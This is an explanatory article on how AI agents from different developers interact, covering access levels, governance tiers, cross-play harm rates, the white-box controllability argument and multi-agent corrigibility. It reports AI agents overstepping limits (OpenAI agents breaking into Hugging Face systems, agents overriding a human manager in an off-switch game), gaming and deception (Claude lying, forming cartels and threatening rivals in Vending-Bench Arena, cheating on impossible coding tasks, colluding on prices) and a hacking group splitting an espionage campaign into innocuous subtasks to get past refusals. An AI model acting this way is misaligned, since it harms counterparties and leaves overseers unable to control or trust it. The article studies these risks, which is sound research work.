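# Interaction Effects Between AI Models from Different Developers

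## Agents, companies and who can see inside what

Interaction effects between AI models from different developers are outcomes that arise when AI systems from separate companies deal with one another, and that testing each system without the other would not have predicted. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can search, buy, book, negotiate or write software for someone with little supervision. As firms and their customers adopt agents, those from different companies will exchange messages more often. Each company can examine its own side of the exchange, but normally nobody can examine both, so it matters greatly who built each agent, who set it up and who can inspect it.

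### How a model becomes an agent

A model is a trained neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A computer uses the weights to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and returns more text. It cannot open a web page or pay for anything until someone connects it to software that carries out those actions.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as running a loop with three steps. First, the model writes out a next step towards the goal. Second, the software carries out that step, for example by running a search or filling in a form. Third, the software returns the outcome to the model as new input. According to the study, this loop separates an agent from a single prompt to a chatbot because it lets the system respond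 to a failed approach by trying another. The study uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools, memory and services attached to it. This section doesn't need that distinction and uses "scaffold" to cover both, including instructions, tools, memory and permissions.

An agent is a model plus its scaffold. Two agents on the same model can behave differently if one has a credit card and strict instructions and the other has neither. A firm can also start a hundred copies of one agent, and each copy has its own conversation record and counts as a separate agent.

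A shopper, for example, wants a refurbished laptop for less than $600 and uses an assistant app to buy one. The firm behind the app rents its model from a large AI company, developer A, and adds its own instructions, a web browser, a memory of her past purchases and permission to charge her card up to a limit. The shop also has an agent, built on a model it rents from another company, developer B. This agent answers questions and may cut the price by up to 10%. The two agents exchange a few messages, agree on $560 and complete the sale before the shopper hears about it.

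A developer is a company that trains a model, here A or B. A deployer configures an agent and puts it to work, as the app firm and the shop each do. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The shopper is one principal and the shop is the other, so the shop is both a deployer and a principal. For either side, the counterparty agent is the agent acting for the other side. A company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains the GPT models and sells ChatGPT Agent directly to the public.

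These parties differ in what they can change. Developer B can retrain its model. The shop can rewrite the instructions or lower the discount limit, but it cannot change the model's weights. The shopper can ask for something else or stop using the app.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI the terms software testers have long used to describe how far into a program an inspector can reach. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read and change the weights, train the model further, and watch the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer.

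A black-box tester cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss a fault that only one odd phrase triggers. A white-box tester can use the model's internal numbers to search for such a phrase, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a dormant ability appears. Black-box access also makes it hard to tell which part of a system produced a result. If the shop's agent refuses a discount, the refusal could come from the model, the shop's instructions or a filter on the output. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Even someone who holds the weights may lack this access.

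Grey-box access lies between these extremes, but papers define it differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the network's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Charnock and colleagues also count some kinds of further training as grey-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for the position of a company that deploys another firm's model. Such a company has the prompts, the logs and the records of tool use, but sees nothing of the network itself. This definition is more useful for dealings between companies, since the shop and the app firm are both in that position.

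Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm that deploys another company's agent. Over several weeks, the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The firm can compare logs and prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and must reason from a stand-in model, with much less confidence. This case involves a single agent, whereas the laptop sale involves two, and each company can properly inspect at most one of them.

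The table applies these positions to the shop's agent, on the assumption that both deployers rent their models over the internet.

| Part of the shop's agent | Developer B | The shop | The app firm | Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prompt (the shop's standing instructions) | Passes through its servers; the contract may bar it from keeping or reading the text | Yes | No | No |
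| Tools and permissions | Only as far as the prompt and the tool calls reveal them | Yes | Only what the shop's agent advertises | No |
| Logs | Model inputs and outputs, as far as it keeps them | Yes, including actions and tool calls | No; it has its own agent's record of the exchange | No; it has its own model's inputs and outputs, as far as it keeps them |
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Messages sent to its agent | The same messages, once its own model receives them as input |

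The same table applies to the shopper's agent, with the sides swapped. The shopper sees what the app shows her. The whole negotiation passes through Developer A's model as text, and Developer A could study in detail how that model produced its half, but the developer may not know which model wrote the other half. If the shop runs a model whose weights anyone can download, the shop has white-box access to that model, and so does anyone else who knows which model it is.

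Some of the blanks in the table are deliberate. Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, treats the agent at the other end as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the caller gets a card describing what the agent can do and how to reach it, an ID for the task, and the task's successive states. Public documents add little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and lists no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. Most of the agents do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI, so the shop may not know that it is bargaining with software.

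Outside evaluators have only the access each developer grants them, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as often no more than black-box access. The exceptions it gives include tests in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had deeper access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These two government bodies have therefore seen more of both companies' models than either company can ordinarily see of the other's.

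Access also shrinks over time. Activations, and the exact text the model was processing at a given moment, rarely remain available after the exchange. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a developer can update a rented model without notice, so an outsider who later reruns the same conversation may be testing a different model.

### Three tiers of governance

What a company can see of another company's agent depends partly on engineering and partly on what the two companies have agreed. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the agreement, specifically by how much governance any two interacting agents are guaranteed to share.

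Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the shop's stock agent passes figures to its sales agent, the shop can read both logs, rewrite both sets of instructions and switch either agent off. Errors can still spread between the agents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) commissioned the study and published a summary under the same title, which describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and been corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been one. An organisation that runs all the agents can at least trace such an error back to the first false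 message.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with common rules, which they negotiate or accept from a marketplace operator. The rules may cover liability, disputes and message formats, but each organisation still governs only its own agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, the buyer notices the mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Somebody could correct this fault if it happened inside one company, but here the seller already holds a commitment, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Neither company could have tested the whole arrangement in advance by itself, which Reid and colleagues call the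 joint evaluation gap.

No central body governs an open environment. Reid and colleagues think it is safest to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A deployer can respond by giving its agent narrow goals and few tools, or by adopting voluntary standards and looking for counterparties that have done the same. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance, but the identity registers and reputation systems it needs are mostly immature.

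The laptop sale could fall under either of the last two headings. If the app firm's agent signs in as a known customer who has accepted the shop's terms and whom the shop can rely on to keep them, the sale is federated. If the agent arrives anonymously through the public website, it is open. The models and messages might be identical in both cases, because the tier depends on how organisations deploy their agents, not on how capable the agents are.

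The tiers also omit who trained the models, which matters a great deal for effects between developers. They record only who governs the agents. A single company can run one agent on developer A's model and another on developer B's, and it governs both agents but cannot see inside either model. The Department lists deliberately mixing models as a suggested control, because agents on the same model tend to share blind spots. Conversely, agents from two unconnected companies may well interact while running on the same family of models, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

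### How often agents from different companies meet

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Agents were mainly used in two ways. Some worked inside one organisation, writing code, doing research or arranging calendars, where a person or a program could check the result. Others dealt with customers and had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from documents or answering questions from a handbook. When a firm did chain several agents together, one typically handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time.

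That evidence comes from conversations (the acknowledgements name ten people) and gives no rate of contact. Broader surveys don't measure contact either. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A company can do that without its agents ever interacting with another company's agents.

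Several commercial systems already put an agent on one side of a negotiation. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, but Reid and colleagues note that people still negotiate for Walmart's suppliers and for most of the carriers. The agents on the other side may come from consumers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets individuals run agents that check in to flights and navigate customer-service systems, and those individuals don't need a compliance department's approval to use one. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents are starting to use services that companies built for people.

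Agents built on different developers' models also interact without exchanging messages. Contributors to OpenClaw use Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agents to write much of its code, so one developer's agent works on files that another developer's agent has changed. Reid and colleagues count such shared files as a full link between agents, because what one agent writes changes what the next one does. Counting only negotiations and purchases therefore understates how much these agents interact.

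*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes open bargaining between agents of different people and organisations as "what comes next". It also describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which agents bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees without human intervention. The market closely resembled the laptop sale, except that the agents on both sides were Claude.

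## What an interaction effect is, and what "no single developer can test" means

Suppose the laptop sale takes place ten thousand times, always between an agent on developer A's model and an agent on developer B's. Some of the sales go wrong in a way that somebody defined beforehand, for example because the shopper pays for a machine she did not ask for. The share that goes wrong is the harm rate, h(A,B). Two agents on A's model can make the same sale to each other, which gives h(A,A), and two agents on B's model give h(B,B). With invented figures, the rates form this matrix:

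| | Dealing with A's model | Dealing with B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 1% | 8% |
| B's model | 8% | 1% |

Researchers call it self-play when a model runs with copies of itself, and cross-play when it runs with a different model. The self-play rates lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Developer A can study its own self-play rate in as much detail as it likes, because it has the model's weights, can write both agents' instructions and can read everything they send each other. Developer B can do the same for its own model. Neither developer has that kind of access to both models in the cross-play run, where the rate is 8%.

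The interaction effect is the gap between the mixed rate and the average of the two self-play rates:

I = h(A,B) − [h(A,A) + h(B,B)] / 2

Here I is 8% − (1% + 1%)/2, or 7 percentage points. In 10,000 sales, 800 go wrong, rather than the 100 you would expect from the self-play results.

The average is a convention, and it is the natural forecast if each agent contributes half of its usual faults and the combination itself has no effect. Besides self-play, a developer can test its agent on its own with people or scripted partners. Strictly, an interaction effect is whatever none of these tests would have predicted, but the quantity I is an estimate based on self-play alone.

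Mixing models can also help. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) scored pairs of negotiating models on their joint efficiency. When the two sides' goals clashed, GPT-5 Mini scored 68.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.7% when each was paired with a copy of itself. Paired with each other, they scored 79.8%, almost 14 points above the average of those two scores. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible.

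### Hanabi: good on the diagonal, terrible off it

In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players try to lay down five stacks of cards in order, for at most 25 points. They share a small supply of hints about colour and number, so good players give hints extra meanings that are not in the rules.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents by self-play, using a method called SAD with four network designs and three random starting points for each. The agents scored 23.97 on average with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. Testing each agent only with its training partner would not have revealed the problem. Each agent had developed private conventions that the others didn't share. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard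 the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

A simpler game shows why this happens. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. Two agents that trained separately have about a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they score 0.11 on average. Although the 0.9 lever is slightly worse in self-play, it is a far better choice with a stranger because it is the only lever that stands out.

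Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called other-play, which shuffles the labels separately for each player during training. In Hanabi the labels are the card colours, so a convention tied to one colour no longer helps. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task raised it to 17.65 without other-play and to 22.07 with it, while the self-play score stayed at about 24 throughout. All these agents came from one laboratory, so the experiment shows what separate training can do but doesn't show what training at separate companies would add.

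*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of that question, whether differences in code make matters worse. It compared 11 implementations of other-play in a different cooperative game, Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, which is no meaningful difference. But a single team produced all 11 implementations, and every agent followed the same training rule, whereas competing AI companies have not agreed on one.

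Language models seem to cope better with Hanabi than the older agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that mixed teams of language models reliably scored between the weaker model's self-play score and the stronger one's. If that held everywhere, the value of I could never exceed half the difference between those two scores, and it would be zero for two equally good models.

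It does not hold everywhere. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal without losing points. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The rules do not specify which animal the light stands for. The first player can avoid the problem by removing a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, and this worked well with its own copies. In one failed game, it was paired with GPT-5.2, whose written reasoning treated "light on means dog" as the natural convention. Greater capability did not reliably help either, as the small model Qwen3-14B removed the wall more consistently than the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

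The two results may differ because people have written a great deal about how to play Hanabi, which any language model could have learned from, but nobody has written down what this light means. Even with that shared reading, when Hayler and colleagues ran a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures came from players who assumed different conventions.

### What the formula leaves out

A single rate for the pair ignores who does what. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two models half a maze map each and had them agree on a route, with a score of 1 for reaching the goal. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, because o3 partly copied the vaguer style in which its partner had opened. Hayler and colleagues deal with this by averaging over both assignments of roles:

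J(i,j) = ½ [J(i first, j second) + J(j first, i second)]

Averaging makes sense for a game. But in a market where A's model mostly buys and B's mostly sells, the average would mix a common case with a rare one. It is better to keep both rates, with rows for buyers and columns for sellers.

The matrix also has one row per model, but the interactions are between agents, and each agent is a model with a scaffold. Ramesh and colleagues gave their Hanabi players a fuller prompt, with strategy advice and a list of what each card could still be. This prompt raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average and lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1. A model therefore needs one row for each materially different scaffold.

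Results from pairs of models also don't predict results from larger groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model had to coordinate without communicating. The paper compared their results with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Many models beat it in most types of two-player game, but most fell below it in team games with three possible actions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in competition with each other, with instructions to value long-run profit. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

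Finally, the matrix does not show how interactions change over time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of a 2025 study of multi-agent risks, lists agents adapting to one another as a source of dangerous feedback loops. A test of one sale will not reveal a fault that builds up over a hundred, as when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology book cost millions of dollars. Sometimes the rate being measured does not settle. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets of four sellers for 200 rounds, using models from four companies. Two sellers using GPT were enough to keep any market from settling.

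### Four readings of "cannot test"

The claim that no single developer can test for these effects could mean any of the following:

- Developer A cannot read or change the weights of B's model, so it can never look inside both halves of an exchange.
- A has no list of the models its agents will meet, and some of them do not exist yet.
- A does not know how deployers have configured those models, because their instructions, tools and spending limits are private.
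- The partners change after A's release, whenever B updates its model or a shop rewrites its instructions.

A good objection is that any developer can rent a rival's model and run the pairing itself. Outsiders such as Davidson, Hayler and Lee have already paired models from different companies without inside access. The tests can also be inexpensive. Lee used each company's cheapest model, and at the list prices he gives, all the text those models wrote in 220 runs cost about $36, with input charged separately. So A can measure h(A,B) for models on sale today.

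Once A can run the pairing, lacking B's weights mainly makes it harder to find rare harms and to explain failures. If a test produces no harm in n runs, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs would rule out a rate of 1%, and a rate of 8% would show up almost at once. To rule out a harm that happens once in 100,000 sales, A would need about 300,000 clean runs. Without B's weights, A can't search both models directly for the trigger, and it may learn that a pair fails without learning why.

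For now, the missing list of partners is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because three model families power nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. A handful of pairings therefore covers much of the market, though the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Even with an account, A cannot access a model that its rival has not yet trained.

The objection has little force against private configurations, because a rented copy of B's model is not the shop's agent. When Keppo and colleagues told one of two otherwise identical sellers to care only about short-term profit, the price rise fell from 22% to 10%. When they gave one seller less data about its rival's past prices, the rise fell to 7%. Both changes helped customers in those markets, but a developer that tested only the standard set-up would have overestimated the price rise by a factor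 of two or three. A can guess at likely instructions and try many versions. It can also send test buyers to the real shop, if the shop allows it.

The problem of models changing after release remains in full. Developer A can retest every pairing on the day Developer B ships an update, but by then A's agents are already interacting with the new version in public.

No single developer, then, can measure before release how often its agent will cause harm among the agents it will actually meet, configured as their deployers will configure them. Developers can still measure a good deal about how their agents behave with other agents, but so far they have published very little of it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked for multi-agent tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. He found only Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation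 of competing vending businesses, and some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

### Hard cases

Harm can rise in a mixed pair because one developer's model is faulty. Suppose B's model causes harm in 15% of sales between its own copies, A's in 1%, and the mixed pair in 8%. The harm rate for A's customers is eight times higher in the mixed pair, but I = 8% − (1% + 15%)/2 = 0. I should be zero here, because B could have found the fault by testing copies of its own model together.

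The case is harder to classify if B's fault disappears in self-play. Imagine that B's agents quote prices without naming the currency. Two copies of B both assume US dollars, so their sales go through. A's agent assumes Australian dollars, and its sales go wrong. I is now large, although most engineers would blame B, because I measures what self-play failed to predict, not who is at fault. A scripted partner that asked "which currency?" might have exposed the problem, in which case it would not be an interaction effect in the strict sense, whatever the value of I. Self-play sometimes catches such mismatches too. Davidson and colleagues saw two copies of Grok-3 get lost in a maze because one gave the row first and the other read it as the column.

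Copies of one model can also fail together because they share blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even inside a single organisation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in a group of ten copies working together, and found that a group's output did not track the model's general ability. Tests of a lone agent would miss these group failures, but a developer can run ten copies of its own model without anyone else's help. The failures belong on the diagonal, where a model meets itself and I is zero by construction.

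If the app firm and the shop both rent developer A's model, the sale pairs that model with itself, and A can study both sides from the inside. This is self-play for A, but each deployer is still dealing with an agent it doesn't know, and private configuration and later changes remain obstacles. Any resulting effect is an interaction effect between companies' agents, but not between different developers' models.

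In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The failure lies on OpenAI's diagonal rather than between developers, because the agents were OpenAI's own and Hugging Face was the victim. Anderson thinks the public evidence suggests that the group made the failings of individual agents worse, although he adds that the agents that joined in may already have been misbehaving. Either way, none of the four obstacles prevented OpenAI from testing how its agents behave as a group. It held the weights, chose the configuration and had itself switched off its monitoring systems for those evaluations.

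## Does inside access to each model make the combination safe?

The Hugging Face attack shows that inside access doesn't prevent trouble by itself. But some researchers think it makes AI far easier to control than people are. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued this in the late-2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Belrose (2023) had introduced the core of the argument earlier that year in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calling it "the white box argument".

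### The white-box argument

Belrose begins with parents and pet owners, who shape other minds through role models, rewards and punishments because they can't see which neurons fire or how strongly they connect. This works better than one might expect, but children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents tell them.

A developer, by contrast, can read and change every number in a neural network, and standard training depends on this. Backpropagation calculates how to change the weights to improve the network's score on whatever the developer has chosen to measure. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. Belrose infers that a network can hardly hide a harmful plan from this process, because the plan runs on the same weights that training adjusts, and training will tend to remove a plan that doesn't improve the score. She sees a parallel in the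 brain's reward system, which also adjusts circuits directly. That system is crude, but it reliably gives people empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge.

A later post, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that experience has borne this out, because models get better at doing what their developers intend as developers train them harder. One of its examples is a test in which a ChatGPT-based trading agent bought shares on inside information when colleagues pressured it. Clear instructions for or against such trades moved the rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%, respectively. A reader replied that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt told it to report the problem instead.

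Belrose asserts that developers have complete access to a network and that gradient training uses this access to give the network the dispositions they want. Both premises are disputable. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. But gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the network, so the objection applies more to a developer's ability to check the result than to its ability to train the model.

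Even if both premises are true of developer A's model and of developer B's, it doesn't follow that the two models behave well together. That conclusion also requires the premise that a system of well-shaped parts is itself well-behaved. Belrose's argument concerns one AI and the people training it, so anyone who applies it to several companies' agents has to add this composition premise and defend it.

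### Why the composition premise does not come for free

Belrose borrows her idea of alignment from the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls an assistant aligned with an operator if it tries its hardest to do what that operator wants. This defines alignment relative to a single operator. In the laptop sale, one agent can be perfectly aligned with the shopper and the other with the shop, but the definition doesn't cover what happens when the shopper and the shop want different things. A disposition that seems acceptable in one agent can also cause trouble when two agents have it. Belrose lists the desire for revenge among the things a reward system reliably produces, and two agents that both retaliate can keep a quarrel going after a single misunderstanding.

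Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argues that competition and coordination problems would leave him pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution. In the comments on the post, Belrose replied that her arguments hold in a very wide range of cases, provided developers align AI by white-box optimisation and don't rely on "carrot-and-stick incentives or prompt engineering". Between companies, however, incentives and prompts are nearly the only tools available. Developer A's agent can offer B's agent a better price, threaten to leave or word a message carefully, but it can't run gradient descent on B's model, which is as closed to A as the child's brain in Belrose's comparison.

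Belrose also relies on developers' control over everything an AI sees, but B's agent writes part of what A's agent sees. In the same discussion, Sam Marks raised a similar worry that developers may align a system in a controlled laboratory and then release it into a world where many of its interactions are with other AI systems and hard to monitor. Pope and Belrose expect controllable AIs to help control their successors, but a developer that uses its current model to supervise its next one has inside access to both.

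### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical counterexample to the composition premise. The counterexample concerns corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

They build on a model with one agent and one human. The agent is considering an action and can carry it out, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait for the human to decide. The human knows what the action is worth but sometimes chooses badly. The agent counts as corrigible if waiting looks at least as good to it as either alternative. Suppose its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is. Then the agent waits exactly when

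|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent therefore defers only when it is unsure, and it defers less to a human who makes more mistakes. If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

Suppose a firm has two advertising campaigns, with one agent in charge of each and one marketing manager over both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48. Since 0.48 is under the limit, each agent would wait for the manager if the other agent were off. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each cell shows the result agent 1 expects, followed by the result agent 2 expects.

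| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can then gain by changing its choice alone, and no other pair of choices is stable in this way. Both agents have overridden the manager, although each would expect a higher payoff if both waited. They launch because an agent that waits gives the manager the option of running only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

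Corrigibility does carry over if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate ones, because each agent's best choice then doesn't depend on what the others do, however many there are. But a small departure from this sum can be enough to make an agent act when it would otherwise wait. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action would wait if it were alone. If the two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15, and the other agent is going to act anyway, this agent expects its own action to add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts.

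The advertising figures support only limited conclusions. Both agents start just inside the limit, and agent 1 deviates for a gain of 0.02. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other rules for combining payoffs, but they leave the plots to an extended version. Their agents choose simultaneously, answer to a single human principal, can't communicate and don't learn. Communication might help, but Agrawal and colleagues expect several principals to make matters worse.

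In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example closer to the case of separate companies. Two nations' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is therefore better if the other system will wait, and acting is better if it will act. Suppose one system believes the other will wait with probability p, assuming the other doesn't switch itself off. Waiting is then worth 2 + 4p and acting is worth 3 + p, so the system should wait if p is above one third. Each government can study its own system closely and still not know whether the other side's system will wait.

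Agents in these models defer only when they expect a higher payoff from deferring. Developers could try to build agents that put deference first, whatever the payoff. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a ranking of this kind, with deference to humans among several safety values and task reward last. An agent that worked this way should wait even if it expected the other agent to act. In the cable crisis, it would then get 2 while its rival got 4, which would give whoever deployed it a reason to choose a less patient agent.

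### What happens in teams of aligned models

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the composition premise in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy and others in a software team. In both settings, teams of aligned models produced solutions that served the business goal better but were less ethical than those of a single aligned model. Over repeated runs, the teams also produced the most effective and the least ethical solutions.

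These teams had a common goal, and Anderson describes the comparison as between an organisation of agents and the same underlying model working alone. In the terms of the previous section, the failure is on the diagonal, and a developer could discover it without anyone's help. That makes it stronger evidence against the composition premise, because the premise failed where it should have been easiest to satisfy.

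A team can go wrong by dividing the work so that no member sees anything objectionable. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed these to other Claude agents. An agent can be right to carry out its subtask if it doesn't know what the result is for. Checking each agent's refusals separately would therefore miss the problem, and when the subtasks go to different companies' models, no developer sees them all.

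Agents can also copy one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) attributes collective misalignment among individually aligned agents to conformity. Anderson sees signs of this in the Hugging Face attack, where one of OpenAI's agents cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue, though it may already have been misbehaving.

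### Training against many kinds of partner

The best defense of the white-box argument is that A doesn't need access to B's model, because A can train its own model with so many different partners that its good behavior carries over to unfamiliar ones. Belrose comes close to this defense in her answers to critics, where she stresses how many controlled experiments a developer can run and suggests letting an AI learn in different environments to see what happens.

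To do this, A assembles a pool of partners. The pool might contain A's older models, rented models from other companies, simple scripts and agents with instructions to cheat. For each practice deal, A draws a partner, runs the deal and scores the result. Gradient descent then changes A's model and leaves the partner alone. If θ stands for the weights of A's model, b for a partner, D for the pool and R for the score, A is looking for the weights that give

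max over θ of E[R(θ, b)], with b drawn from D

This is the highest average score over the pool, and a rented account is enough to estimate it. Other-play gives some reason for hope, since it made Hanabi agents much better at playing with partners they had not trained with.

However, the average covers only partners in the pool. Suppose training brings the harm rate down to 0.1% with those partners, and 5% of the agents that A's model later meets are of kinds the pool did not contain. The training result doesn't show how often harm occurs with these unfamiliar agents, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to about 5.1%. A can add more partners to the pool, but it can't add B's future models.

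A large pool of practice partners is not necessarily varied. If they all run on the same model, a thousand of them might provide only as much variety as a few different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents on the same model began building a game together, and 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

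A also has to decide what to reward. If it rewards cooperation, its model may become too easy to lead. OpenAI trains agents to assist a coordinating agent, and Anderson reports that the company thinks this was an important reason its agents readily deferred to one another. Rewarding suspicion has drawbacks too. Anthropic tested Claude models with four sources of information, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In another test, each agent in a group of four held facts that the others lacked, and the group could reach the right answer only if the agents spoke up and believed one another. Groups of Mythos 5 agents got it right about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

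Anthropic concludes that making a model more or less trusting overall can't fix both problems, because reducing one makes the other worse. That seems right, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better judgement about whom to believe is at least possible. The tests used scripted sources and other Claude agents, so they don't show how well a model would judge a partner from another company, let alone one whose developer has trained it to seem trustworthy.

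### What happened in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing vending businesses, comes closest to a public test of this reply. According to Anderson, Anthropic introduced training to help Claude withstand adversarial agents, and Claude then began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and some business-specific training. It left both out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

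This partly supports the optimists. Anthropic saw the problem, traced it to a cause in its own training and removed it, which is how the feedback loop in Belrose's essay should work. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training at once, so we can't tell from the outcome how much each contributed, and other differences between the models may also have mattered. Anderson doesn't report whether Opus 4.8 became easier for other agents to cheat.

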